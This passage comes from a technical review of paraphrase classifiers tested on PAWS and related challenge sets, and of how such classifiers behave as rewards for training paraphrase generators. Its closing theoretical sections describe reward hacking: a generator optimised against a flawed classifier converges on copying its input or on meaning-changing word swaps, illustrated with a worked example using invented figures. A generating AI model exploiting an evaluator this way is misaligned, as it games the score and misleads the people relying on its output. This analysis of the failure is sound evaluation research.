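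The label counts suggest why. Among QQP pairs with the same words, paraphrases outnumber non-paraphrases four to one. PAWS-QQP adds about 8,200 non-paraphrases with high overlap and only about 3,800 paraphrases, so in the combined training data non-paraphrases outnumber paraphrases nearly two to one among such pairs. A classifier that still relied on overlap would lower its loss by adopting the opposite shortcut and treating complete overlap as a sign of a non-paraphrase. BERT's falling accuracy on paraphrases in Utama and colleagues' experiment looks like a mild form of this. The identical pairs prevent the classifier from rejecting even a sentence paired with itself. Zhang and colleagues don't report how low the scores would go without those pairs.

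(The identical pairs probably also explain why the development set has fewer paraphrases than the 31.3% for PAWS-QQP as a whole. If 8% of the training pairs are identical, only about 25% of the others are paraphrases.)

Keeping these pairs has a side effect when the classifier is used as an evaluator. A classifier retrained on PAWS should score a meaning-changing swap low, but it is also explicitly trained to score a copy high. The high score is correct as a judgement of meaning, but it means that retraining on PAWS, as Zhang and colleagues did it, does not discourage a generator from copying. By making swaps less rewarding, it may make copying relatively more rewarding.

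### Wikipedia sentences and transfer between domains

On PAWS-Wiki, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores 55.8%. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on the 49,401 human-labelled training pairs and tested it on 8,000 others. They also tried training first on about 650,000 noisier pairs, in which every swap was labelled a non-paraphrase and every back-translation a paraphrase.

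| Model | Accuracy, human-labelled pairs only | Accuracy, noisy pairs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOW | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| DecAtt | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| DecAtt with BiLSTM | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| ESIM | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM | 71.1 | 80.8 |
| DIIN | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 91.9 |

BOW exactly matches the trivial baseline, and DecAtt is about one point above it. Both models use little beyond the words themselves, so this is good evidence that the balancing worked and that the words alone barely predict the label in PAWS-Wiki. Zhang and colleagues also replaced DecAtt's word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, which depends on the surrounding words, and accuracy rose by 11.5 points, or by 33 with the noisy pairs. This isolates the effect of context better than comparing DecAtt with BERT, which differ in many other ways.

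DIIN performs nearly as well as BERT, although it has 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million. The two models also make different mistakes. DIIN correctly classified 280 of 687 pairs that BERT got wrong. An evaluator that combined them might be harder to fool than either alone, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

Ideally, repairing an evaluator with PAWS pairs would also improve it on other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying DIIN's training data and measuring its AUC on three test sets. Random scores would give an AUC of about 28 on PAWS-QQP and 44 on PAWS-Wiki.

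| Training data | QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QQP only | 95.2 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 95.3 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 95.3 | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP, PAWS-Wiki and extra swaps | 95.3 | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| QQP and both PAWS sets | 95.1 | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| All of the above | 95.3 | 89.9 | 93.8 |

The extra swaps are 30,397 labelled Wikipedia pairs for which there were no matching back-translations, only 9.6% of them paraphrases.

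Training on pairs from one source improves results on the other, but much less than training on that other source directly. The 49,401 Wikipedia pairs raise the AUC on Quora swaps to 58.5, while a quarter as many Quora pairs raise it to 77.8. If DIIN had learned only how word order affects meaning, the source of the sentences should matter less. Part of what it learned must be specific to the kind of sentence, or to the way raters judged it. The scores in the QQP column stay between 95.1 and 95.3 throughout.

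### PAWS-X

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended PAWS-Wiki to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professionals translated 4,000 evaluation pairs into each language, except for a few that made no sense, and a machine translated the training pairs. The best version of BERT, trained on all seven languages together, scored between 83.1% (Japanese) and 90.8% (French) on the six new languages. BOW averaged 52.7% when trained on the translated pairs, slightly below the 54.6% that always answering "no" would score.

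The results show that learning word order from word counts is difficult in languages other than English too. But all these models had PAWS training data, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained only on ordinary pairs in those languages takes the overlap shortcut. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark that combines ten test sets, includes 14,000 pairs from PAWS-X. Of these pairs, 56% are non-paraphrases, so a score on them needs to be well above 56% to mean much.

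PAWS-X also revealed some faults in the original PAWS. The translators had to leave out sentences such as "Park Green took over No", which Yang and colleagues think came from the swapping step. Of about 2,000 test pairs, BERT got 32 wrong in all seven languages, and some of these had incorrect labels. In one such pair, Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in one sentence and Thomas Wright Hill marries "Sarah Lea" in the other, yet the pair is labeled a paraphrase. But the 32 pairs are only 1.6% of the test set, too few to explain why BERT accepted nine in ten non-paraphrases after training on QQP.

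### From scrambled questions to generated text

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to choose fluent swaps and people to label the pairs. Despite the name "Paraphrase Adversaries", neither step involved a paraphrase classifier, so the pairs were not selected for fooling one. The 90% acceptance rate is therefore a fair estimate of how often a BERT trained on QQP accepts fluent, meaning-changing swaps of Quora questions. If a generator trained on Quora questions writes such a swap, the evaluator will probably approve it.

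PAWS doesn't measure how often a generator would write a word swap. About 72% of the PAWS-QQP development pairs are non-paraphrases, but that share results from how Zhang and colleagues made the dataset. If 1% of a generator's candidates were swaps, a paraphrase filter that accepted 90% of swaps would let through 9 swaps per 1,000 candidates, which many users would tolerate. If a third were swaps, the filter would be close to useless. PAWS swaps are at least more plausible as generator output than random scrambles would be, because PAWS filters its sentences for fluency and a generator that begins by imitating human paraphrases will mostly write fluent sentences.

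Training with a reward also depends on how a swap scores against the generator's other outputs, which may include good paraphrases that use quite different words. PAWS has only high-overlap pairs, so it can't show whether "Flights from Florida to New York" would outscore "Please find me a plane to Florida, leaving from New York". There is a hint in Utama and colleagues' results, where their BERT model accepted 88.4% of ordinary QQP duplicates and 90.2% of the PAWS-QQP non-paraphrases, so a word swap was no more likely to be rejected than a genuine rewording. But we can't tell from acceptance at a threshold of 0.5 how high the scores were, and some of the rejected QQP duplicates may have been mislabelled.

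The PAWS development and test sets contain no copies, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how an evaluator scores copying by a generator. They also contain few of the errors in which a generator drops an important word or replaces it with one that means something else. A classifier could reject every PAWS swap and still accept a question about analogue devices as a paraphrase of one about analogue clocks.

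The retrained BERT's 85% accuracy warrants even more caution than the 33.5%. A sample of failures is enough to show that a classifier has a weakness, but showing that it is safe to optimise against requires knowledge of cases outside the sample, because a generator in training moves towards whatever scores well, including the swaps that the classifier still gets wrong. DIIN's AUC on Wikipedia pairs was 92.9 when it trained on Wikipedia pairs and 70.5 when its PAWS training pairs came from Quora, although the swapping procedure was the same. A generator's output would also come from a different procedure than the training pairs did.

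## Repair experiments and tests of newer models

Retraining with PAWS pairs requires someone to first spot the shortcut and pay people to label thousands of counterexamples. Other researchers train on QQP and try to weaken the shortcut by changing the training procedure or adding data from other tasks. They use PAWS only for testing.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues first checked whether a stronger pretrained model would be enough. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. In 2020, after training on QQP, the smaller RoBERTa scored 42.6% on the PAWS-QQP development pairs and the larger one scored 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for BERT. All three scored below the 72% that a model would get by always answering "no". *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) compared models pretrained on English, Kannada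 and artificial data, and found them equally vulnerable to PAWS-QQP.

Longer training helped slightly. BERT's accuracy on QQP levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when QQP accuracy levels off therefore produces a classifier that relies on word overlap more than it needs to.

Tu and colleagues proposed multi-task learning as a repair. They trained one pretrained model on QQP and three entailment datasets (MNLI, SNLI and HANS) in turn, with a separate output layer for each dataset, so that every dataset adjusted the shared part of the model. None of the added data came from PAWS. BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, and RoBERTa's from 42.6% to 51.7%. Neither model lost accuracy on QQP, where BERT went from 90.8% to 91.3% and RoBERTa from 91.5% to 91.7%.

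Removing 228 non-paraphrases with complete word overlap from QQP and retraining BERT lowered its PAWS-QQP accuracy from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. So 0.06% of the training pairs accounted for most of the improvement. Leaving out HANS, itself a challenge set about word overlap, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The entailment data seem to have helped mainly by letting BERT learn more from the few counterexamples already in QQP.

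The multi-task BERT is still far from usable as an evaluator. In *Mind the Trade-off*, an ordinary BERT trained on QQP accepted 97% of the PAWS-QQP paraphrases. If the multi-task BERT accepted the same share, its accuracy implies that it rejected only about 26% of the non-paraphrases, up from about 12%.

### Down-weighting the easy pairs

Another approach makes easy training pairs count for less. It usually requires a researcher to say which feature makes a pair easy, such as word overlap. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tried to do without that knowledge:

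1. They trained a copy of BERT on only 500 QQP pairs, going through them four times. With so little data, a model tends to pick up surface patterns and to be very confident in them.
2. They had this shallow model predict the labels of the remaining training pairs. If it gave the correct label a probability b close to 1, they treated the pair as one that surface patterns can solve.
3. They trained the main BERT with less weight on those pairs.

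The simplest version multiplies a pair's loss by 1 − b, so a pair with b = 0.95 counts for a twentieth of its normal weight. Another version, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label during training and rescales them to add up to 1. Training changes only the main model's parameters. On pairs the shallow model already gets right, the main model can lower the loss only a little, so it learns mostly from the other pairs. Only the main model makes predictions at test time.

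The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall for one label. The last two columns were calculated for this report from the paper's PAWS scores, assuming that 31% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in PAWS-QQP overall.

| Training | QQP duplicates, F1 | QQP non-duplicates, F1 | PAWS paraphrases, F1 | PAWS non-paraphrases, F1 | Paraphrases accepted | Non-paraphrases accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
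| Ordinary | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 | 97% | 90% |
| Product of experts, hand-made overlap features | 84.3 | 91.4 | 50.3 | 61.2 | 71% | 50% |
| Product of experts, shallow model | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 | 50% | 35% |
| The same, with annealing | 80.7 | 89.3 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 66% | 51% |

The rise from 17.6 to 69.4 on non-paraphrases overstates the repair, because always answering "no" would score about 82 on that measure. The repaired classifier rejects far more swaps, but it also rejects half of the true paraphrases. It accepts true paraphrases 15 points more often than swaps, compared with 7 points for ordinary BERT. Hand-made overlap features give a gap of 21 points and a smaller loss on QQP, so knowing the shortcut in advance still helped.

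Annealing gradually evens out the example weights during training to recover some of the lost QQP performance. When Utama and colleagues used the simpler reweighting method and let the weights become fully equal by the end, the PAWS scores fell back to those of ordinary training, because BERT relearned the shortcut once the easy pairs counted in full.

### Paraphrases that share few words

A classifier that relies on overlap might also make the opposite error, and reject "Please find me a plane to Florida, leaving from New York" because it shares too few words with "Flights from New York to Florida". Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, collected pairs to test for this error. They count two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other, which they call mutual implication, and they checked this with a RoBERTa entailment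 classifier. They measured how similar the wording was with BLEURT, a learned metric that usually gives scores between −2.2 and 1.1.

They showed crowdworkers a sentence and paid them, in dollars, for each rewrite:

reward = mi / (1 + e^(5 × BLEURT))²

Here mi is 1 if the entailment classifier finds mutual implication and 0 otherwise. Workers earn about 85 cents for a rewrite with a BLEURT score of −0.5, 25 cents for one at 0, and about half a cent for one at 0.5. They could check the reward and revise before submitting, and every attempt they checked went into the dataset, which has 5,007 pairs from 1,631 source sentences. About 53% of the attempts passed by having mutual implication and a BLEURT score of at most 0.5.

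The entailment classifier and BLEURT both make mistakes. The entailment classifier judged that "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" imply each other. BLEURT gave −0.871 to "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful.", apparently because of the misspelling, so a low score doesn't always mean that two sentences share few words. Since the labels come from the entailment classifier, a paraphrase classifier's correct answer can be counted as an error on this dataset.

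Nighojkar and Licato then trained RoBERTa on paraphrases from Twitter and tested it on 1,261 of the new pairs. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The acceptance rates below follow from the MCC, the F1 score and the number of pairs with each label.

| Training data | MCC | F1 | Paraphrases accepted | Non-paraphrases accepted |
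| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter pairs | 0.218 | 0.743 | 79% | 59% |
| Plus 3,746 pairs written by crowdworkers | 0.440 | 0.809 | 85% | 42% |
| Plus about 138,000 pairs from a generator trained on the same reward | 0.525 | 0.816 | 79% | 26% |

Nighojkar and Licato attribute the low initial score to paraphrases with little word overlap, but the acceptance rates suggest otherwise. Before retraining, the classifier accepted four in five of the paraphrases, and most of its errors were false acceptances. After retraining on all the new data, it accepted no more paraphrases but far fewer non-paraphrases. The experiment shows that the classifier did badly on unfamiliar pairs, but it is weak evidence that classifiers miss paraphrases because the wording differs.

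Similarity scores show the problem more directly. *ParaFusion* (Jayawardena and Yapa, 2024) used ChatGPT to write varied paraphrases of sentences from existing datasets, then measured the cosine similarity of each pair with several embedding models. With a small version of RoBERTa, the average similarity was 97% for the original PAWS pairs and 63% between sentences from three back-translation datasets and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. Some of those rewrites may have drifted in meaning, but a threshold of 80% would reject the typical rewrite and accept the typical PAWS pair.

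### How fixing one error can leave another

Training on PAWS rewards a classifier for attending to word order, but PAWS has no pairs that share only half their words or almost none. How the classifier behaves on such pairs depends on its other training data.

In 2024, Michail, Clematide and Opitz used *PARAPHRASUS* to test XLM-R, a multilingual model similar to RoBERTa, after training it on PAWS-Wiki alone. It misclassified only 15.2% of the PAWS-X pairs, but it accepted as paraphrases 46.6% of the pairs that human raters had scored between 0 and 3 out of 5 for similarity, none of which are paraphrases. A third test used simple paraphrases from a linguistic annotation manual, such as two sentences that both express a boy's wish for a girl to believe him, one using "desire" as a verb and the other as a noun. XLM-R rejected 31.4% of these paraphrases.

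The researchers suspected that XLM-R had been trained on too few easy non-paraphrases, so they replaced one sentence with a random one in some of the non-paraphrase pairs. Doing this to a quarter of the pairs lowered the average error across the benchmark from 27.5% to 26.3%. Doing it to three quarters raised the error to 36.8%, and XLM-R then accepted 85% of the merely similar pairs as paraphrases, presumably because it had learned to treat any two related sentences that way. An evaluator trained on both QQP and PAWS would have had more varied training data, so these figures probably overstate how badly it would do.

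Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, found a similar loss with embedding models. Deng's AUC is the probability that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase, for which chance is always 0.5, not the precision-recall AUC used for PAWS in 2019. After training on PAWS-Wiki, three small embedding models reached 0.87–0.93 on PAWS-X. On QQP pairs chosen so that overlap didn't predict the label, their AUC fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. Their correlation with human similarity ratings also dropped, from almost 0.9 to about 0.6.

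### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector without seeing the other sentence. Without special training, embedding models still do poorly on PAWS. Deng tested 19 such models on 900 English PAWS-X pairs, after matching the average overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, and their AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Size made little difference, and a model with seven billion parameters reached only 0.61.

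Deng also built a question-answering test in which some stored sentences had a twin with swapped words. For queries whose correct sentence had a twin, the cosine between embeddings picked the correct sentence 47% of the time, about the same as choosing between the twins at random.

Two other studies compare a free rewording with a sentence that keeps the words but changes the meaning, a comparison that PAWS doesn't allow. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, altered the graphs and generated new sentences from them. One alteration swaps two roles, so "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Others add a negation, replace a word with its opposite, remove a detail or make a word more general. An embedding model succeeds if it puts the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence.

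Li, Michail and colleagues built one set of tests from PAWS paraphrases, which have an average word-count similarity of 0.9 to the original, and another from ChatGPT paraphrases, which average 0.4. They expected the second set to be harder because the altered sentence keeps most of the original's wording and the true paraphrase doesn't, so a model that relies on shared words should choose the altered sentence. Role swaps make up only 15% to 19% of the altered sentences. Two annotators each checked 100 sentences from each set and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

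Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on recent embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The models were almost perfect when the false paraphrase named a different person or place. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as which noun is the subject and which the object. Swapping departure and destination changes a relation.

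Standard benchmarks can hide this dependence on wording. When *PTEB* (2025) paraphrased the test texts with a language model before scoring the embeddings, average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets.

### Models that read both sentences together

Models that read the two sentences together can solve most of the problem, but not all of them do. Deng tested six rerankers, which take a pair of texts and return one score, on the same 900 pairs. BGE-reranker-large reached an AUC of 0.94. Two others, trained to match search queries with passages, scored about 0.55, no better than the weakest embedding models. They were trained to judge relevance, and "Flights from Florida to New York" is relevant to "Flights from New York to Florida" even though it means something different.

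Large language models are the other obvious candidates. For *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, with three yes-or-no questions. They asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". Llama misclassified 44.7%, 40.7% and 38.1% of the PAWS-X pairs respectively, compared with 44% for always answering "no".

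Elsewhere Llama did much better. With "paraphrases" in the prompt, it accepted 12.9% of the merely similar pairs and rejected 9.0% of the manual's simple paraphrases, well below XLM-R's error rates on both. Its average error over the benchmark was 20.9%, against XLM-R's 27.5%. With "semantically equivalent" instead, it accepted only 2.4% of the similar pairs but rejected 34.7% of the simple paraphrases. The wording of the prompt therefore changes how strict a language model is as an evaluator.

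Adding four labelled PAWS examples to the "paraphrases" prompt lowered the PAWS-X error to 39.0% but raised the share of simple paraphrases that Llama rejected from 9.0% to 29.9%. This is the same trade-off as in the debiasing experiments, though no training took place here. All three prompts also failed on some pairs where changing the word order doesn't change the meaning, such as "The disaster saddened the girl" and "The girl was saddened by the disaster".

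Deng's 2026 results show that not all language models share Llama 3's weakness on PAWS. Deng gave several models no examples, asked them for yes-or-no verdicts on smaller sets of 150 to 300 pairs, and measured the AUC. Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, reached 0.92 with 3 billion parameters, 0.94 with 7 billion and 0.99 with 32 billion. Llama 3 and Mistral 7B got about 0.61.

However, the internal states of Llama and Mistral contained most of the information needed to classify the pairs. Deng gave each model both sentences and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal state after the last word. The probe's AUC was 0.90 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, and it fell to chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one. A small classifier on top of such a model may therefore be a better evaluator than the model's own yes-or-no answer.

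Deng trained probes only on QQP and tested them on PAWS-X, where their AUCs were 0.83 and 0.85 for two Qwen models, 0.72 for Llama and 0.70 for Mistral. In 2019, classifiers trained on QQP ranked PAWS-QQP pairs little better than chance. The newer models seem less dependent on overlap, but Deng used QQP pairs with matched overlap, which made overlap much less useful for predicting the labels. Training on QQP as released might give worse results.

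### Contamination and the meaning of a high PAWS score

PAWS has been public since 2019, so a language model may have seen its pairs and labels during pretraining. Deng removed training pairs that closely resembled test pairs before fine-tuning the embedding models, but this doesn't change the language models' pretraining data. Deng also replaced content words with invented ones, and probes that read both sentences together kept their advantage. This is some evidence against memorisation for the probes, but it doesn't cover the yes-or-no verdicts, where the large gap between Qwen and Llama could partly reflect different pretraining data. Deng's paper is a single-author preprint whose code isn't public yet, and it includes no commercial model from 2026.

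Even without contamination, a high PAWS score shows only that a classifier can handle fluent swaps like those in PAWS. A generator that searches for other kinds of errors may still find some that the classifier misses. An AUC of 0.94 means that a random non-paraphrase scores higher than a random paraphrase 6% of the time. If a generator tried 20 random non-paraphrases and their scores were independent, the chance that at least one scored higher than a random paraphrase could be as high as 71% (1 − 0.94²⁰).

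Combining several classifiers may give little protection against word swaps, because the classifiers tend to make errors on the same pairs. Deng tested this with probes on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. When one probe misclassified a PAWS pair, another was 2.9 to 5.7 times as likely as usual to misclassify it too. Averaging all six gave an AUC of 0.963, slightly below the 0.970 of the best single probe.

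## Theoretical argument: which outputs a classifier reward favours

Challenge sets measure how a classifier scores a fixed set of pairs, but training a generator depends on which of all possible outputs the classifier scores highest. The formulas for the classifier and the training objective largely show which output that is.

### Copying as the optimum

Li and colleagues train their generator to make its expected reward as large as possible. For an input X, this is

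J = Σ p(Y) M(X, Y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs Y, and p(Y) is the probability that the generator writes Y. J is a weighted average of scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. It reaches that value only if the generator puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or divides it among several that tie. If M(X, Y) is highest when Y = X, the best possible generator under this objective copies every input.

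Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that neither a faulty reward nor too little exploration causes this collapse onto one output in language models, because it would happen even with a perfect reward. In a footnote, they concede that for tasks such as translation, people may only want the single best output. The same could be true of paraphrasing, since someone who needs one rewrite loses little if the generator always gives the same good one.

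Some scores are designed so that an exact copy of the input always gets the maximum. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis, 2020) measures meaning by the cosine between sentence vectors, which is always 1 for an exact copy. A classifier may not give a copy its highest score, because it learns its scores from labelled pairs and may never have trained on a sentence paired with itself. Zhang and colleagues kept identical pairs in the PAWS training data for this reason, and the LSTM trained on QQP rejected about a tenth of the questions paired with themselves. For those questions, the highest-scoring output is some other sentence, possibly a trivial edit.

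A flawless classifier would give a score of 1 to a copy of the input and to every true paraphrase, so a generator would earn the same reward for any of them. A real classifier's score expresses confidence, and it is usually higher for a copy than for a free rewording. Even a small difference makes copying optimal. If the copy scores 0.99, the generator with the highest reward copies the input whether the best paraphrase scores 0.98 or 0.3.

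### Why DecAtt can't detect a swap

The classifier of Li and colleagues is a version of DecAtt, the decomposable attention model. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, designed it to work without word order. Let x₁, x₂, … be the word vectors of the input and y₁, y₂, … those of the output. F, G and H are small networks with learned parameters. The model computes its score in three steps:

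1. For each input word xᵢ, it forms a weighted average of the output's words, x̄ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ. The weight wᵢⱼ is exp(F(xᵢ)·F(yⱼ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the output's words. For each output word yⱼ, it forms an average ȳⱼ of the input's words in the same way.
2. It compares each word with its average, which gives the vectors G(xᵢ, x̄ᵢ) and G(yⱼ, ȳⱼ).
3. It adds up the vectors for each sentence, u = Σᵢ G(xᵢ, x̄ᵢ) and v = Σⱼ G(yⱼ, ȳⱼ), and the score is M(X, Y) = H(u, v).

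Reordering the output's words while keeping the input fixed does not change the score, because it changes neither u nor v. Each x̄ᵢ is a sum over the output's words, and each term depends on the word but not its position, so x̄ᵢ stays the same, and so does u. Each ȳⱼ depends only on the word yⱼ and the input, so it moves with its word. The vectors G(yⱼ, ȳⱼ) are therefore the same but in a different order, and their sum v is unchanged.

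"Flights from Florida to New York" therefore gets the same score as a copy, and so does "York to from Flights Florida New". This holds for any parameter values, so no training data can correct it. Even after training on PAWS-Wiki, DecAtt stayed within about a point of the trivial baseline on that dataset. If copying the input is optimal under such an evaluator, every reordering of the input is also optimal.

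Parikh and colleagues report that DecAtt reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI, a standard entailment dataset. This equalled the best earlier model in their comparison, which read the words in sequence and had nine times as many parameters. In one of the mistakes they list, DecAtt judged that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play". A version of DecAtt with some information about the distances between words made the same mistake, as did an LSTM-based model.

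### What position codes change

The first step of the proof fails when Li and colleagues add position codes to DecAtt. "Florida" is the sixth word of "Flights from New York to Florida" and the third word of the swapped version, so it has a different vector in each, and the averages and sums can differ. But the classifier can still learn to give position very little weight, in which case the swap scores almost as high as the copy. Training on QQP does little to prevent this, because the dataset has so few non-duplicate pairs in which both questions use the same words.

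Models such as BERT depend on position codes in the same way. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) cites Wang and colleagues (2020), whose theoretical comparison showed that BERT without position codes is essentially a bag-of-words model.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, measured how much classifiers with position codes use those codes. They took QQP pairs, half of them duplicates, that classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had labelled correctly, and changed the first question in each pair. When they randomly shuffled its words, 83.2% of the predictions stayed the same. When they instead swapped two random nouns, 86.9% stayed the same, and average confidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. On MRPC, 96.5% of predictions stayed the same after the noun swap.

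These percentages overstate the problem, because a classifier should go on rejecting a non-duplicate after its words have been swapped. But even if the classifiers still rejected every non-duplicate, they must have accepted at least 74% of the altered QQP duplicates and 93% of the altered MRPC paraphrases to reach these totals. (Some of the swaps produce nonsense, such as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", so this is a cruder test than PAWS.)

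Pham and colleagues also trained the same pretrained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy on this task to 50.7%, about chance. Position codes therefore provide usable information about word order, but models trained on QQP or MRPC leave much of it unused.

### The optimum with a penalty

Many training methods discourage the generator from moving far from where it started. They subtract a penalty from the expected reward:

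Σ p(Y) R(Y) − β Σ p(Y) log(p(Y) / p₀(Y))

R(Y) is the reward for output Y, p₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the generator hasn't changed, and grows as the generator favours outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. Li and colleagues' objective has no such term, but Garg, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning*, used one when they trained the language model GPT-2 to reword customer-service agents' replies. Their reward averaged four scores, including one for changing the wording.

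*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the optimum. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the proof adds a term with a multiplier λ for that constraint, then sets the derivative with respect to each p(Y) to zero:

R(Y) − β (log(p(Y) / p₀(Y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for p(Y) gives

p*(Y) = p₀(Y) × exp(R(Y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique and traces the formula back to control theory and statistical physics. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

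For two kinds of output with different rewards, Z cancels:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

A large β keeps the odds close to those of the starting model. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring output, as it does without a penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from the expected reward itself. The penalty opposes that pressure without removing it, so its strength needs careful tuning.

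### An invented example

Suppose a starting model copies its input 5% of the time, writes a good paraphrase 30% of the time and makes a meaning-changing swap 0.1% of the time. Its other outputs are poor. These probabilities and the rewards in the table are invented. The last three columns give the optimum from the formula, in per cent.

| Output | Starting probability | Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.05, copies get 0 | β = 0.02, copies get 0 |
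| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 5.0 | 0.99 | 87.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Swap | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 94.2 |
| Good paraphrases | 30.0 | 0.80 | 11.7 | 90.9 | 5.8 |
| Poor outputs | 64.9 | 0.30 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

At β = 0.05, the copy's reward advantage of 0.19 over a good paraphrase multiplies its relative odds by exp(3.8), or about 45. The copy goes from one-sixth as likely as a good paraphrase to more than seven times as likely.

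Setting the reward for copies to 0 removes them almost completely. This works well at β = 0.05, where good paraphrases rise from 12% to 91%, although one output in eleven is now a swap. At β = 0.02, the generator nearly always alters the meaning. Without any penalty, it would write only swaps, because they have the highest remaining reward, 0.97.

Banning copies doesn't change the odds between swaps and good paraphrases, because removing one output from the formula leaves the ratios among the others the same. At β = 0.05 the odds stay at one to ten. The classifier scored swaps higher than good paraphrases even before the ban, but copies hid this. At β = 0.02 with copies allowed, 99% of outputs would be copies and fewer than 1% swaps, so someone checking a sample would notice the copying but might miss the swaps.

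The example treats trivial edits as copies, so the ban covers them too. If the ban covered only exact copies, and 1% of the starting model's outputs were trivial edits that score 0.98, those edits would receive 53% of the probability at β = 0.05 and 94% at β = 0.02. Swaps become the main problem only when the ban also covers trivial edits.

An upper limit on the score has a different effect from a ban on repeated text. Siddique and colleagues accept an output only if its similarity to the input lies between two thresholds. In the example, an upper threshold of 0.95 would exclude both the swap and the copy, because the classifier gives them nearly the same score. It would also exclude any good paraphrase that scored above 0.95.

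### Would swaps win in practice?

Under the formula, the reward can only raise the probability of outputs that the starting model already produces. If that model wrote one swap in a million outputs instead of one in a thousand, swaps would make up only 1.6% of outputs at β = 0.02 with copies banned. Training also has to sample a swap before it can reinforce it. Garg and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 8 outputs each, or 3,200 outputs. At one swap per thousand, that is about three swaps, each for a different input, so a run of this length would probably stop far short of 94%. A longer run would sample more swaps. Li and colleagues' generator can copy single words from its input, so swaps are at least easy for it to write.

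Pham and colleagues' shuffled questions mostly kept their labels despite being gibberish, so a classifier reward may do little to discourage gibberish. The penalty does discourage it, because a good starting model gives it a very low probability. That leaves fluent swaps, which many sentences don't have. Zhang and colleagues' filters passed only about 3% of candidates, though they were stricter than a generator would be. A starting rate of 0.1% is therefore more plausible for questions about flights between two cities than for Quora questions in general.

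The least supported assumption is that swaps score higher than good paraphrases. With starting odds of 1 to 300, a swap must score about 5.7β higher than a good paraphrase to become as likely, which is 0.29 at β = 0.05 and 0.11 at β = 0.02. The example's lead of 0.17 is enough at β = 0.02 but not at 0.05. No experiment described so far measures this gap on a generator's own outputs. BERT accepts PAWS swaps and ordinary QQP duplicates at similar rates, but that doesn't show which score higher. Pham and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.98, which suggests that many genuine duplicates already score close to 1. That would leave swaps little room to score higher.

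The example also gives all good paraphrases the same reward. Suppose instead that half of them score 0.95 and half 0.65, so that the average is still 0.80. At β = 0.02 with copies banned, the swaps' share falls from 94% to under 2%, because the formula gives so much weight to the better-scoring half. Swaps make up most of the outputs only if they score higher than the best paraphrases available for that input, or very nearly as high. This is more likely for inputs that are hard to reword without changing most of the words.

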